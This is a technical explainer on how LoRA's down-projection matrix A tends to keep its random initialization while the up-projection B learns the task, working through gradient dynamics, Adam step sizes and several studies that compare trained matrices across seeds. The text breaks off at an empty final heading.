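# The asymmetry between LoRA's down-projection and up-projection matrices after training

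## What LoRA's two matrices do and how they start

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large neural network by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. It adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a layer's weight matrix. The entries of A start out random and the entries of B start at zero. In several studies, A ends training close to its starting values, while B comes to reflect the task. A is the natural place to look for which inputs a trained adapter (the pair A and B) responds to, but much of what A contains may predate the training.

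### The update, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Much of a layer's computation consists of multiplying these vectors by weight matrices. A weight matrix W₀ with d_out rows and d_in columns turns an input x of d_in numbers into an output W₀x of d_out numbers. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets the entries of W₀. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix.

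In 2021 Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W₀ and learning the change to it separately:

W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA

The down-projection A has r rows and d_in columns, and the up-projection B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is small and caps the rank of the update ΔW, which is the number of independent directions in which the update can act. The constant α sets the update's overall strength. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing by r makes the size of the update depend mainly on α rather than on r.

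The example throughout is a square layer with d_in = d_out = 4096 and an adapter of rank r = 16. The width is realistic; *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same figure to show how small the rank is by comparison. W₀ has about 16.8 million entries. A and B together have r(d_in + d_out) = 131,072, or 1/128 as many. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA had 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and used a third of the GPU memory.

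The layer first multiplies an input x, a vector of 4096 numbers, by A. This takes the dot product of x with each of A's sixteen rows (the sum of the pairwise products of their entries) and gives sixteen numbers. Multiplying by B then weights each of B's sixteen columns by the corresponding number and adds them up, which gives a vector of 4096 numbers again. The layer scales that vector by α/r and adds it to W₀x. With α = 32, a common choice, the scale is 2. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.peft.lora* carries out the computation in this order and never forms the full 4096 × 4096 update.

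In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) describe A as extracting features from the input and B as using those features to create the output. The correction depends on x only through the sixteen numbers in Ax, so different inputs that produce the same sixteen numbers get the same correction. Because there is no threshold between A and B, almost every input produces some non-zero numbers, and an adapter responds to inputs to varying degrees rather than switching on for some and staying off for the rest.

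Two points of notation cause confusion. He et al. write the update as AB because they store weight matrices with the input dimension first, but their A is still the down-projection. Many language models also contain weight matrices named "down_proj" and "up_proj", which are unrelated to LoRA's A and B. An adapter attached to a model's down_proj has its own down-projection and up-projection.

### Rank 1: a read vector and a write vector

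In the simplest case, r = 1, A is a single row a, B is a single column b, and the adapter adds α(a·x)b to the layer's output. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, call a the read vector and b the write vector. The read vector turns the input into one number, which scales the write vector. Flipping the sign of both vectors leaves their product unchanged, so the sign of a·x is meaningful only once the sign of b is fixed.

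A rank-1 adapter therefore produces one number per token for each matrix it adapts, which makes it convenient to interpret. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) adapted all seven attention and MLP matrices in every layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. This gave them 448 numbers per token, each the projection of a matrix's input onto a read vector, which they studied much as others study the activations of single neurons.

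At higher rank, BA is a sum of r such products, one for each row of A and its matching column of B. This split into pairs is not unique, because replacing B by BG and A by G⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged for any invertible r × r matrix G. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the apparent importance of one rank coordinate can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. Even doubling A and halving B rescales every entry of both matrices without changing the model, so the raw factors need to be interpreted with care.

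### The standard start

LoRA's standard initialization draws each entry of A independently and uniformly between −1/√d_in and 1/√d_in, and sets every entry of B to zero. Because B is zero, BA is also zero, so at step 0 the adapted model computes exactly what the pretrained model computes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used this initialization and could not improve on it. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used it, with r = 16 and α = 32.

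The torchtune code sets this range indirectly, by filling A with a routine named kaiming_uniform_ and passing it a parameter of √5. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019), the routine draws from a uniform distribution whose bound is a gain times √(3/d_in), where the gain for a parameter s is √(2/(1 + s²)). With s = √5, the gain is √(2/6) = 1/√3, so the bound is 1/√d_in.

The original proposal used a Gaussian A instead of a uniform one. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation of the widely used PEFT library, lists the uniform version as the default and the Gaussian as an option, along with several schemes that start A from data or from the pretrained weights. Comparing a trained adapter with its starting point therefore requires knowing which scheme was used. Starting with A at zero and B random also leaves the model unchanged at step 0. *The Impact of Initialization* (2024) found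 that this reversed start works less well on average, possibly because it requires smaller learning rates.

In the running example, the bound is 1/64, or about 0.0156. A uniform distribution on that range has a standard deviation of 0.0156/√3, or 0.0090. A row of 4096 such entries has a norm (its length as a vector) of about 64 × 0.0090 = 0.577, which hardly varies between rows because each has so many entries. An input whose entries have a typical size of 1 has norm 64, and each row of the untrained A turns it into a number with a typical size of about 0.58. So A returns sixteen numbers that depend on the input even before training, and only the zeros in B keep them from affecting the model's output.

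Training then changes both matrices, usually with the optimiser Adam. At each step, the training code computes a gradient for every parameter, which is the rate at which the model's error would change if that parameter changed. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam instead divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. This largely cancels the gradient's overall scale, so each step is roughly the size of the learning rate, a constant chosen in advance. Thinking Machines infer from this that the initial size of A divided by the learning rate determines how many steps it takes to change A substantially. At a learning rate of 0.0001, an entry of A with size 0.0090 needs about 90 full steps in the same direction to move by its own size, and more if the gradient keeps changing sign.

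### Measuring change and similarity

The displacement is the trained A minus the initial A, written A₀. Its size is easiest to judge relative to that of A₀. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the running example, the Frobenius norm of A₀ is about 2.31.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. The result is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for opposite ones. Two independent random vectors in a high dimension d are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/√d in size, here 1/64 or 0.016. Even a cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from the zero expected for random directions. A trained row with a cosine of 0.9 to its own starting row has kept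 most of its direction.

Comparing A's rows one at a time is unreliable because G can mix them, as described above. Comparing row spaces avoids this problem. The row space of A is the set of all sums of multiples of its rows, and it stays the same under any invertible mixing. The adapter can respond only to the part of x that lies in this space, since any part perpendicular to every row contributes nothing to Ax. In the running example, the row space is a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space.

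Subspace overlap measures how closely two r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space coincide. Each subspace is represented by r perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The score is the sum of the squared cosines between every vector in the first set and every vector in the second, divided by r. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces score r/d on average, which is 0.0039 here, because each of the r² squared cosines averages 1/d. Hu and colleagues used a similar score in the original LoRA paper, and Liu and colleagues use this one to follow adapters during training.

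Singular values describe how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. Any matrix can be written as a sum of terms, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a non-negative number, called a singular value, and sends it out along another direction. The input directions are mutually perpendicular, and so are the output directions. ΔW has at most sixteen nonzero singular values, and when it has all sixteen, the corresponding input directions span exactly the row space of A. Liu and colleagues' overlap on the input side of ΔW therefore measures A's row space, even though they compute it from the product. By the standard theory of random matrices, A₀ has sixteen singular values of nearly equal size, between roughly 0.54 and 0.61, so an untrained A has no strongly preferred direction.

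The inputs to a layer are larger on average along some directions than others. The input second-moment matrix Σ describes this pattern. It is the average of xxᵀ (the table of all products of pairs of entries of x) over the inputs x that reach the layer. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·x)², which is the part of the inputs' average squared length that lies along v. Zhu and colleagues use the covariance of the inputs, which equals Σ when the inputs average to zero, but inputs inside a language model generally don't. De Schamphelaere and colleagues, for example, subtract an average activation before comparing vectors, to reduce the influence of a component that the activations share.

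This affects even an untrained row. If one direction carries half of the inputs' total squared length, then half of the row's squared response comes from that direction, on average over random draws of the row. Ranking texts by how strongly the row responds will tend to put those with a large component along that direction near the top, and those texts may well have something recognisable in common. The pattern would be real, but it would come from the pretrained model's activations and the random draw of the row.

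The matrix A is input-selective if training made its rows respond to particular inputs. Neither a list of top-scoring texts nor a high overlap between A's row space and the main directions of Σ can establish this without a comparison to A at initialization, because the structure may have been there from the start.

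## Why B learns first when it starts at zero

How closely a trained A resembles its initial values depends on the size of the updates it receives. In the standard setup, B starts at zero, so A's gradient is zero at the first step. Under plain gradient descent, A's updates then grow only as B grows. Adam removes most of this delay, and A's resemblance to its initial values then depends mainly on the size of those values, the learning rate and the number of steps.

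### The two gradients

Let G be the gradient of the loss (the model's error on the training data) with respect to the full weight matrix W. Set the scale α/r to 1 for now, since it multiplies both results equally. A small change δB in B changes W by δB·A, and a small change δA in A changes W by B·δA. Multiplying either change by G, entry by entry, and adding up gives the change in the loss. Rearranging those sums gives:

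gradient for B = GAᵀ

gradient for A = BᵀG

At step 0, B is zero, so the gradient for A is exactly zero. The gradient for B generally isn't, because A₀ is random. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η therefore begins with

B₁ = −ηG₀A₀ᵀ, A₁ = A₀

and at the second step A changes for the first time:

A₂ = A₀ − ηB₁ᵀG₁ = A₀ + η²A₀G₀ᵀG₁

B's first move is proportional to η and A's is proportional to η². Halving the learning rate halves the former and quarters the latter.

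B's head start is temporary. Suppose G stayed fixed, and let σ be one of its singular values, with input direction v and output direction u. Write t for the number of steps times η. For small steps, solving the equations gives A's component along v as cosh(σt) times its starting value, and B's component along u as −sinh(σt) times that same value. At σt = 0.1, B has reached 10% of A's starting component in size, while A has grown by 0.5%. At σt = 1, B has reached 118% and A has grown by 54%. After that, the two grow at increasingly similar rates.

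A row of A also has to grow a lot along v before its direction changes noticeably. In the running example, a typical row's component along any given direction starts at only 1/64 of the row's length. The component along v reaches the row's original length at σt ≈ 4.9, and even then the row's cosine with its starting value is about 0.72. Real gradients fluctuate between batches and shrink as the model fits the data, so this calculation probably overstates how fast A turns under plain gradient descent.

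### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Under it, B changes at the rate −GAᵀ and A at the rate −BᵀG. The product rule then gives

d(BᵀB)/dt = −(AGᵀB + BᵀGAᵀ)

d(AAᵀ)/dt = −(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB)

The right-hand sides are equal, so BᵀB − AAᵀ never changes. With B starting at zero, this means

AAᵀ = A₀A₀ᵀ + BᵀB

Summing the diagonal entries gives ‖A‖² = ‖A₀‖² + ‖B‖², in Frobenius norms. If B grows to a norm of 0.5 in the running example, A's norm rises only from 2.31 to 2.36. No singular value of A can fall below its starting value, so training cannot collapse A onto fewer directions.

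The law does not determine where A's rows point, because AAᵀ contains only the rows' dot products with one another. These stay the same if all sixteen rows rotate together, even to an entirely different part of the 4096-dimensional input space. A nearly unchanged norm is therefore no evidence that A's rows still point in their original directions.

The read vector a in a rank-1 adapter can rotate in practice. Goel (2025), in *LoRA Training Dynamics*, points out that B first grows in proportion to −Ga, where G is the gradient, so a receives updates proportional to GᵀGa. Repeated multiplication by GᵀG is power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's top singular vector. When Goel trained Llama-3.2-1B on an instruction dataset, the cosine between a and the gradient's top input direction started near zero and rose sharply within a few steps, but never reached 1 because the gradient kept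 changing. A row can rotate this way and still keep much of its initial direction. For example, a row with a cosine of 0.5 to a new, unrelated direction can still have a cosine of 0.87 to its initial value.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proved the same conservation law for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Because of this law, the autoencoder's random start permanently determines how strongly the learned representation stretches different directions. Weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero, removes this effect, but more training data does not. The paper also notes that finite steps and momentum break the conservation. Plain gradient descent breaks it only slightly, changing BᵀB − AAᵀ by η²(AGᵀGAᵀ − BᵀGGᵀB) at each step, while Adam departs from it much further.

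### What Adam changes

At step 0, A's gradient is exactly zero, so Adam doesn't move A. At the next step, B's entries are about η in size, so A's gradient is tiny, but Adam cancels the gradient's scale. With the usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, an entry of A then moves by about 0.74η, so the second-order delay lasts only one step. A small gradient still slows A's movement only if it is comparable to the constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

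A then stays near its start because its entries begin at a substantial size. The table extends the earlier estimate of 90 steps. Its values are original calculations for the running example, not measurements. They assume that every step has size η and that an entry's initial standard deviation is 0.0090. The cosines also assume that the displacement is perpendicular to the start.

| Learning rate | Signs of the steps | Steps to move by one initial standard deviation | Cosine with the start after 1,000 steps |
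|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | all agree | about 90 | 0.09 |
| 1e-4 | random | about 8,100 | 0.94 |
| 5e-6 | all agree | about 1,800 | 0.87 |
| 5e-6 | random | about 3.3 million | above 0.999 |

The distance covered by steps with the same sign grows in proportion to their number, while the typical distance covered by steps with random signs grows only with the square root of their number. Covering the distance of 90 same-sign steps therefore takes about 90² random-sign steps. Adam's averaging makes random-sign steps smaller than η, but it also makes neighbouring steps more alike, and over a long run the two effects cancel. Real training falls between the two cases. The common schedule of decaying the learning rate linearly to zero halves the distance that same-sign steps cover.

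How far A moves varies too much for "A barely moves" to be a general fact about LoRA. Training for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 1e-4 could leave A almost unchanged or almost erase its initial values, depending on how consistent the gradients are. At 5e-6, the same number of steps could hardly erase them.

Adam also moves the entries of B by about η per step, so under Adam the two matrices differ in their relative change. After 90 steps in the same direction, an entry of A and an entry of B have both moved by 0.009, but B's entry started at zero, so that movement is its entire value. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-LoRA*, fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters and found that B's norm, though smaller than A's, grew faster. They attribute this to larger updates for B, but equal updates could produce much the same result, because the growth in A's norm understates how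 far A has moved. A displacement 35% as large as A₀ and perpendicular to it raises A's norm by only 6%, while a displacement of the same size accounts for all of B's norm.

### Separate learning rates for A and B

An entry-by-entry comparison also understates how much A's movement changes the adapter's output. For a single input x with output gradient g, G is gxᵀ, and the gradient for A is (Bᵀg)xᵀ. Each row of A's gradient is a multiple of x, so the update is in the direction that most affects the response to x. Suppose the entries of x are normally distributed with a typical size of 1. One Adam step at 1e-4 then changes a row's response to x by about 0.0001 × 4096 × 0.8 = 0.33. The row's initial response is typically 0.58, so two steps change it by more than its starting size, although each step is only about 1% of the row's length. The effect is smaller with varied inputs because the updates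 partly cancel.

The width n (4096 here) matters because a change to A acts through all n input coordinates at once, whereas a change to B acts through only r numbers. In *LoRA+*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) used this difference to argue for separate learning rates. They asked how the rates should change as n grows so that the effect of training either matrix on the output neither vanishes nor explodes.

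- After a few steps, B's entries have a size of about η_B, its learning rate.
- Moving A changes Ax by about η_A·n, which B turns into an output change of about η_A·η_B·n.
- Moving B changes the output by about η_B times Ax, and Ax starts at a size that doesn't depend on n.
- Both effects stay at a fixed size if η_B is constant and η_A shrinks like 1/n.

If A and B share one learning rate η, the first effect requires η to shrink like 1/√n. The second effect then vanishes unless Ax grows with width, which the analysis rules out as unstable. According to the theory, the ratio η_B/η_A should therefore grow in proportion to n, but the theory does not determine the constant.

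The best ratios in practice were much smaller than n. In the LoRA+ experiments, the best ratio for the language model RoBERTa was about 16 with the reversed start (A at zero, B random) and 4 to 8 with the standard one. For Llama models it was about 2 to 4. Accuracy improved by 1–2%, and one RoBERTa run reached the same accuracy in about half the steps. The gains were larger on harder tasks. Llama-7b gained about 1.3% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but equal rates were already nearly optimal on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

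The ratio of B's learning rate to A's matters when interpreting an adapter. If B trains at 1e-4 and A at a sixteenth of that, an entry of A needs about 1,440 steps in the same direction to move by one initial standard deviation, compared with 90 if A also trained at 1e-4. LoRA+ can therefore leave A closer to its initialization while improving the adapter.

### The two zero starts

A second paper, *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024), compared starting A at zero with starting B at zero, using a shared learning rate. Zhu and colleagues had found that both performed similarly, but they may not have tuned the learning rate separately for each.

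Under the reversed start, B's entries have a fixed size from the beginning, so a step on A changes the output by about ηn, where η is the learning rate and n is the width. Stability requires η to shrink like 1/n, and at that rate B hardly moves relative to its size. In the large-width limit, B stays at its random starting values and only A changes. Under the standard start, B is only about η in size, so the same step changes the output by η²n, and η can be as large as 1/√n. At that rate, Ax grows like √n while the adapter's output remains bounded, which Hayou and colleagues call internal instability.

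Their experiments mostly fit the theory. In a synthetic model with widths from 128 to 8192, the standard start had the higher optimal learning rate once the width reached about 512. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large reached 90.69% with the standard start at its best learning rate of 8e-5, and 89.47% with the reversed start at its best rate of 1e-5. The standard start was also more accurate on QNLI, and slightly more accurate for Llama-7b trained on an instruction dataset, but in both cases the two starts had the same best learning rate. The evidence that the standard start performs better is therefore stronger than the evidence that larger learning rates are the reason.

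In this account, the standard initialization works well partly because A's response to its inputs can change a great deal. This is quite different from the view that B does the learning while A stays fixed.

### The kernel account

A line of theory that does treat A as fixed uses the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. For one output of a fully fine-tuned layer, the kernel is simply xᵀx′. For a LoRA layer with α/r = 1 it is

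K(x, x′) = xᵀAᵀAx′ + ‖b‖²xᵀx′

where b is the row of B that produces that output. Training B contributes the first term and training A the second. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, derived the kernel for whole networks. B is zero at the start, so the second term vanishes and only A₀ shapes the kernel. The kernel of an infinitely wide network also stays constant during training. On this view, freezing A only enforces what the theory already assumes, and it should cost little.

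In the running example, the formula's A₀ᵀA₀ term averages 1/768 times the identity matrix over random draws, so multiplying by it preserves the similarity between two inputs on average, but scaled down. A single draw is much noisier, and two perpendicular inputs typically have a cosine of about 0.25 in the sixteen numbers A produces.

The account may not describe real adapters closely. The constancy theorem concerns networks in which every layer is very wide, but a LoRA adapter has a bottleneck of r numbers. Liang and colleagues also argue that the reversed start performs worse because A = 0 makes the kernel degenerate. But they derived their kernel formula by dropping the second term because B was zero. Under the reversed start, B isn't zero, and the second term is the one that remains.

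Their own experiments are mixed as well. They varied the variance of A₀ from 0.001/n to 2/n in BERT-large, a smaller language model. Accuracy on clean data stayed stable, and contrary to their prediction, the variance had little effect on robustness to randomly flipped training labels. They suggest this is because A changes during training. The arithmetic above makes this plausible. At their learning rate of 3e-5 and the default variance, an entry of A needs about 600 steps in the same direction to move by one standard deviation, and their runs lasted up to 10,000 steps. The variance did affect resistance to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger phrase in the training data, so A₀ still had some influence.

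### Changing the size of the start

If both matrices start at non-zero values, A's gradient B₀ᵀG₀ is non-zero from the first step. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) drew both matrices from distributions of equal variance and by default subtracted their initial product from the pretrained weights to keep the model's behaviour unchanged at step 0. On T5-Base, non-zero initialization raised accuracy by up to 10% at learning rates that were too small, and by about 1% near the best rate. Llama 3-8B also benefited mainly at small rates. Leaving out the subtraction made no discernible difference unless the initial values were large. In a review of such methods, He and colleagues agree that they speed up convergence but warn that training instability is a common problem.

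A non-zero B removes the delay in A's gradient but doesn't make A easier to overwrite, because the number of steps an entry needs depends on its own initial size. Li and colleagues ran T5-Base with initial entries 16 times the usual size and a learning rate of 3e-7. At those settings, an entry of A in a layer with 768 inputs would need almost two million steps in the same direction to move by one standard deviation. Training was still nearly twice as fast as with a zero B, even though both matrices must have stayed very close to their starting values.

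Wu and colleagues regard the lasting influence of A₀ as a defect. They argue that when the learning rate is small, the initial response A₀x outweighs the contribution of the updates throughout training. Starting both matrices at zero would not solve this, because both gradients would then be zero and neither matrix would train. Instead, they multiply A by a factor slightly below 1 at each early step until its average size is no larger than B's. This outperformed ordinary training on every model and task they tried.

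Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, measured the influence of A₀ directly. They split the adapter's output into two parts:

(α/r)BAx = (α/r)BA₀x + (α/r)B(A − A₀)x

The first part uses the initial A and the second uses the displacement. Comparing the two parts is a better test than a cosine between A and A₀, since a small displacement aligned with the inputs could dominate the output. In their fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B with the standard initialization, the part from the initial A was larger.

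Liao and Yu call that part noise, which is somewhat misleading because B has learned to use A₀'s random outputs, and if A is frozen this part is the entire adapter. Still, most of these adapters' effect on their layers' outputs passed through input directions that were not chosen by training. Liao and Yu propose starting A smaller, with a variance proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n. In the running example, dividing the initial entries by √n = 64 would give them a standard deviation of 0.00014, which one or two Adam steps at 1e-4 could match. With this start, the learned part dominated in both models, and large ratios between B's and A's learning rates no longer made training collapse.

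### Two separate causes

The gradients GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A have the same form, with each factor's gradient depending on the other factor. If A starts at zero and B starts at random, everything in the first two subsections holds with the roles exchanged. A learns first, B's first change is second order in η, and BᵀB = B₀ᵀB₀ + AAᵀ. Whichever factor starts at random tends to keep its starting values, so a resemblance between A and A₀ is little evidence about A's role in the adapter.

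The other cause is in G itself, and it remains if the initializations of A and B are swapped. Over a batch, G is a sum of terms gxᵀ, one for each token. A's gradient is built from the inputs x and B's from the output gradients g. The inputs have strong common directions that come from pretraining, whatever the new task is, while the output gradients depend on what the task requires the model to change. Under plain gradient descent, the rows of A's displacement are weighted sums of training inputs, so they tend to overlap with the main directions of Σ even when those weights carry little information about the task. Adam rescales each entry separately, which blurs this pattern but doesn't remove its source. Subtracting A₀ from a trained A isolates what training added, but A isn't input-selective just because that displacement points along common input directions.

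Comparing a zero start for B with a zero start for A doesn't separate these causes cleanly, because the random matrix differs in scale as well as position. In the running example, the usual initialization gives a random B a standard deviation of 0.144, 16 times that of a random A. An entry of B therefore needs about 1,440 steps of 1e-4 in the same direction to move by one standard deviation, while an entry of A needs about 90. Liu and colleagues also tried starting A at zero, under reinforcement learning, and used this kind of initialization for B. Zhu and colleagues separate the causes more directly by freezing one random matrix at a time and training the other, and they support the comparison with a theorem about least-squares regression.

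## Measurements of how far A moves in trained adapters

Several groups have compared A matrices from separate training runs, or compared a trained A with its initial value, A₀. They broadly agree that A stays close to A₀ in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and that two trained A matrices resemble each other mainly when they started from the same random values. It is less clear whether A also learns something, because most of the scores used can miss a small learned component when the random component is large.

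### Shared directions in GPT-3

The earliest measurement suggests that A is learned. In the original LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on GPT-3's query and value matrices (two of the weight matrices in each attention layer) from two random seeds, so the two runs started from unrelated matrices. They split each trained A into its singular directions, ordered from strongest to weakest, and computed the overlap between the top i directions of one matrix and the top j of the other. As a baseline, they did the same with two random Gaussian matrices. The trained matrices had several directions in common, more for the query matrices than for the value matrices, while the Gaussian matrices had none.

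Hu and colleagues also compared a rank-8 adapter with a rank-64 one. The strongest directions had an overlap score above 0.5, whereas two random directions in GPT-3's 12,288-dimensional input space would score about 0.00008. The weaker directions mostly didn't match, and they suggested that these contain random noise accumulated during training. Much of that noise was probably there before training began, because A₀ has singular values of nearly equal size and the directions that training does not strengthen remain in the trained matrix.

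Sorting by strength makes this test sensitive because a direction that training reinforces rises to the top of the list, where comparing the top few directions will reveal it. If the overlap were averaged over all 64 directions, a single perfectly shared direction would produce a value of only about 0.02, compared with a chance level of 0.005. Most later studies average over the whole row space, so their finding that A matrices from different seeds look unrelated is compatible with a few shared directions.

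The shared directions are evidence that training moved A consistently, but not that A became input-selective. Both runs started from the same pretrained model, so both could have picked up a strong direction of Σ that has little to do with the task. Hu and colleagues found that the update's top four directions overlapped with the top tenth of the pretrained weights' directions at barely more than 0.2, where chance is 0.1. They did not compare the update with the layer's inputs in the same way.

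### Separating the seed from the task

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks, varying the seed and the task separately. One set of runs used five seeds on a single task, MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. Two more sets used four different tasks, one with a fixed seed and the other with varying seeds. They measured similarity by canonical correlation goodness of fit, which for these matrices equals subspace overlap.

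The A matrices were similar when trained from the same seed on different tasks, but dissimilar when trained from different seeds, whether or not the task was the same. The B matrices were similar across seeds on the same task and dissimilar across tasks.

The gradients explain why B can be similar across seeds. Its first update is −ηG₀A₀ᵀ, so after that step every column of B is a weighted sum of the columns of G₀. If a few output directions dominate G₀, almost any random A₀ moves B towards those directions. The same does not hold for A, because it already has a row space when training begins.

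This account predicts that the pattern should swap if A starts at zero and B at random, and Zhu and colleagues found that it mostly does. Across seeds on the same task, however, the zero-started A matrices were on average less similar than the zero-started B matrices had been. Zhu and colleagues take this difference as support for B's greater importance, but it could also come from the larger scale of a random B, which affects the updates that A receives. Initialization therefore explains most of the original pattern, and only the remainder might reflect a real difference between the roles of A and B.

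### Similar A matrices as evidence of shared knowledge

Two influential papers drew a different conclusion from similar observations. In *HydraLoRA*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained separate LLaMA2-7B adapters for summarisation, answering questions about a given text, and information extraction, using examples from Dolly-15K, a dataset of about 15,000 instructions with answers. They plotted the trained matrices with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. The A matrices for the three tasks overlapped, while the B matrices were easy to tell apart.

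The caption of Tian and colleagues' plot gives a single random seed, 42, so the A matrices for a given layer presumably all started with the same values. The researchers describe the contrast between A and B as "an artifact of the initialization schemes", but still conclude that A learns what the tasks have in common and B learns what distinguishes them.

HydraLoRA uses one A for all tasks and several B matrices, which are weighted by a small trained network. It scored 47.22 on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 45.45 for ordinary LoRA with the same number of parameters. This gain is a good reason to use the design, but it is only weak evidence that the shared A holds knowledge common to the tasks. If one nearly random A serves about as well as another, tasks can share an A that contains no shared knowledge.

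Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, made the same argument for federated learning, in which several clients train on private data and a server combines their parameters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately for three clients on RTE, a GLUE task about whether one text follows from another. They tested an even split of the data between clients, a moderately imbalanced split and a severely imbalanced one. The A matrices were more alike than the B matrices, as measured by average pairwise cosine similarity, and the B matrices grew less alike as the split became more uneven. Their method, FedSA-LoRA, therefore averages A on the server and leaves each client its own B.

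Guo and colleagues checked that A had changed during training by plotting the difference between each client's trained A and its start. The check doesn't show that the clients learned the same thing. Suppose each displacement is δ times as large as A₀ and perpendicular to it, and the two displacements have a cosine of ρ with each other. The cosine between the two trained matrices is then

(1 + δ²ρ)/(1 + δ²)

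When δ = 0.35, the trained matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.89 even if their displacements are unrelated (ρ = 0). Comparing the clients' displacements with one another would have addressed the question directly.

They also offered a theoretical argument. If B is frozen at U, the best A in a linear regression is U⁻¹ΔW, where ΔW is the change the task requires. They inferred that A learns general knowledge because this formula does not contain the input distribution. But it contains ΔW, so clients that need different changes need different A matrices. The formula also assumes that B is frozen and invertible, but in LoRA, B trains together with A and has no ordinary inverse because it is a tall, thin matrix.

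An additional experiment by Guo and colleagues fits the initialization account quite well. VeRA, a variant of LoRA, freezes random A and B matrices and trains only two scaling vectors. The vector attached to A starts with every entry at 0.1, and the one attached to B starts at zero. As in ordinary LoRA, they report more similarity across clients on the A side. Here too, the more similar parameters are the ones that began at the same non-zero values for every client.

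### Changing the seed

Ban and Ji (2025) ran a direct test in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* by repeating the comparison with different starting matrices. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and summarisation tasks from Dolly-15K, the dataset behind the HydraLoRA plot, with either the same seed or different seeds. The A matrices for the two tasks were highly similar when the seed was the same, but those trained from different seeds had little similarity, even on the same task. If A had learned knowledge common to the tasks, some of the similarity should have remained when the seed changed.

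Ban and Ji repeated the test with two simulated clients, each holding 1,493 Dolly examples of different kinds, and again found that the clients' A matrices were similar only when they started from the same values. Guo and colleagues had this setting in mind, and the result largely removes the support that raw similarity gave their interpretation.

The two studies that varied the seed agree about A but not about B:

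| Seeds | Tasks | A in both studies | B in Zhu and colleagues | B in Ban and Ji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| different | same | little similarity | similar | more similar than A |
| same | different | highly similar | dissimilar | roughly as in the other rows |
| different | different | little similarity | dissimilar | more similar than A |

In Ban and Ji's runs, the similarity between B matrices stayed fairly stable even when both the task and the seed changed, possibly because their two tasks were more alike. Both tasks came from the same instruction dataset and used the same prompt template, so fitting either one may have required some of the same changes to the model's output. Whether B is specific to the task therefore depends on which tasks are compared, while the result for A was consistent across both studies.

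### Magnitude and direction

Ban and Ji also compared each matrix before and after fine-tuning on summarisation. A stayed highly similar to its earlier state, while B changed much more. To separate changes in magnitude from changes in direction, they measured the change in each column's length and one minus the cosine between its old and new directions, then averaged each quantity over the columns. A changed mostly in magnitude, and most of the directional change was in B. The pattern was the same in Qwen2-7B trained on 3,000 English examples from another dataset.

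The split gives limited information about A. Each column of A has only r entries, eight in these experiments, and describes how one input coordinate contributes to the adapter's r intermediate values. This differs from the direction of a row, which determines the inputs that row responds to.

Small changes also affect the two quantities differently. If a column with eight entries moves by 10% of its length in a random direction, its length changes by about 3% on average, but one minus the cosine is only about 0.004. For this reason alone, a small perturbation to a matrix will tend to show up as a change of magnitude.

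The comparison is also biased towards showing a large change in B's direction. B has no direction while it is zero, so Ban and Ji measured its change from the second training step. At that point B reflects very little data, so almost any further learning will change its direction substantially. This choice does not affect the finding that A stays near its starting point, because A₀ has a well-defined direction.

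### Sharing A or sharing B

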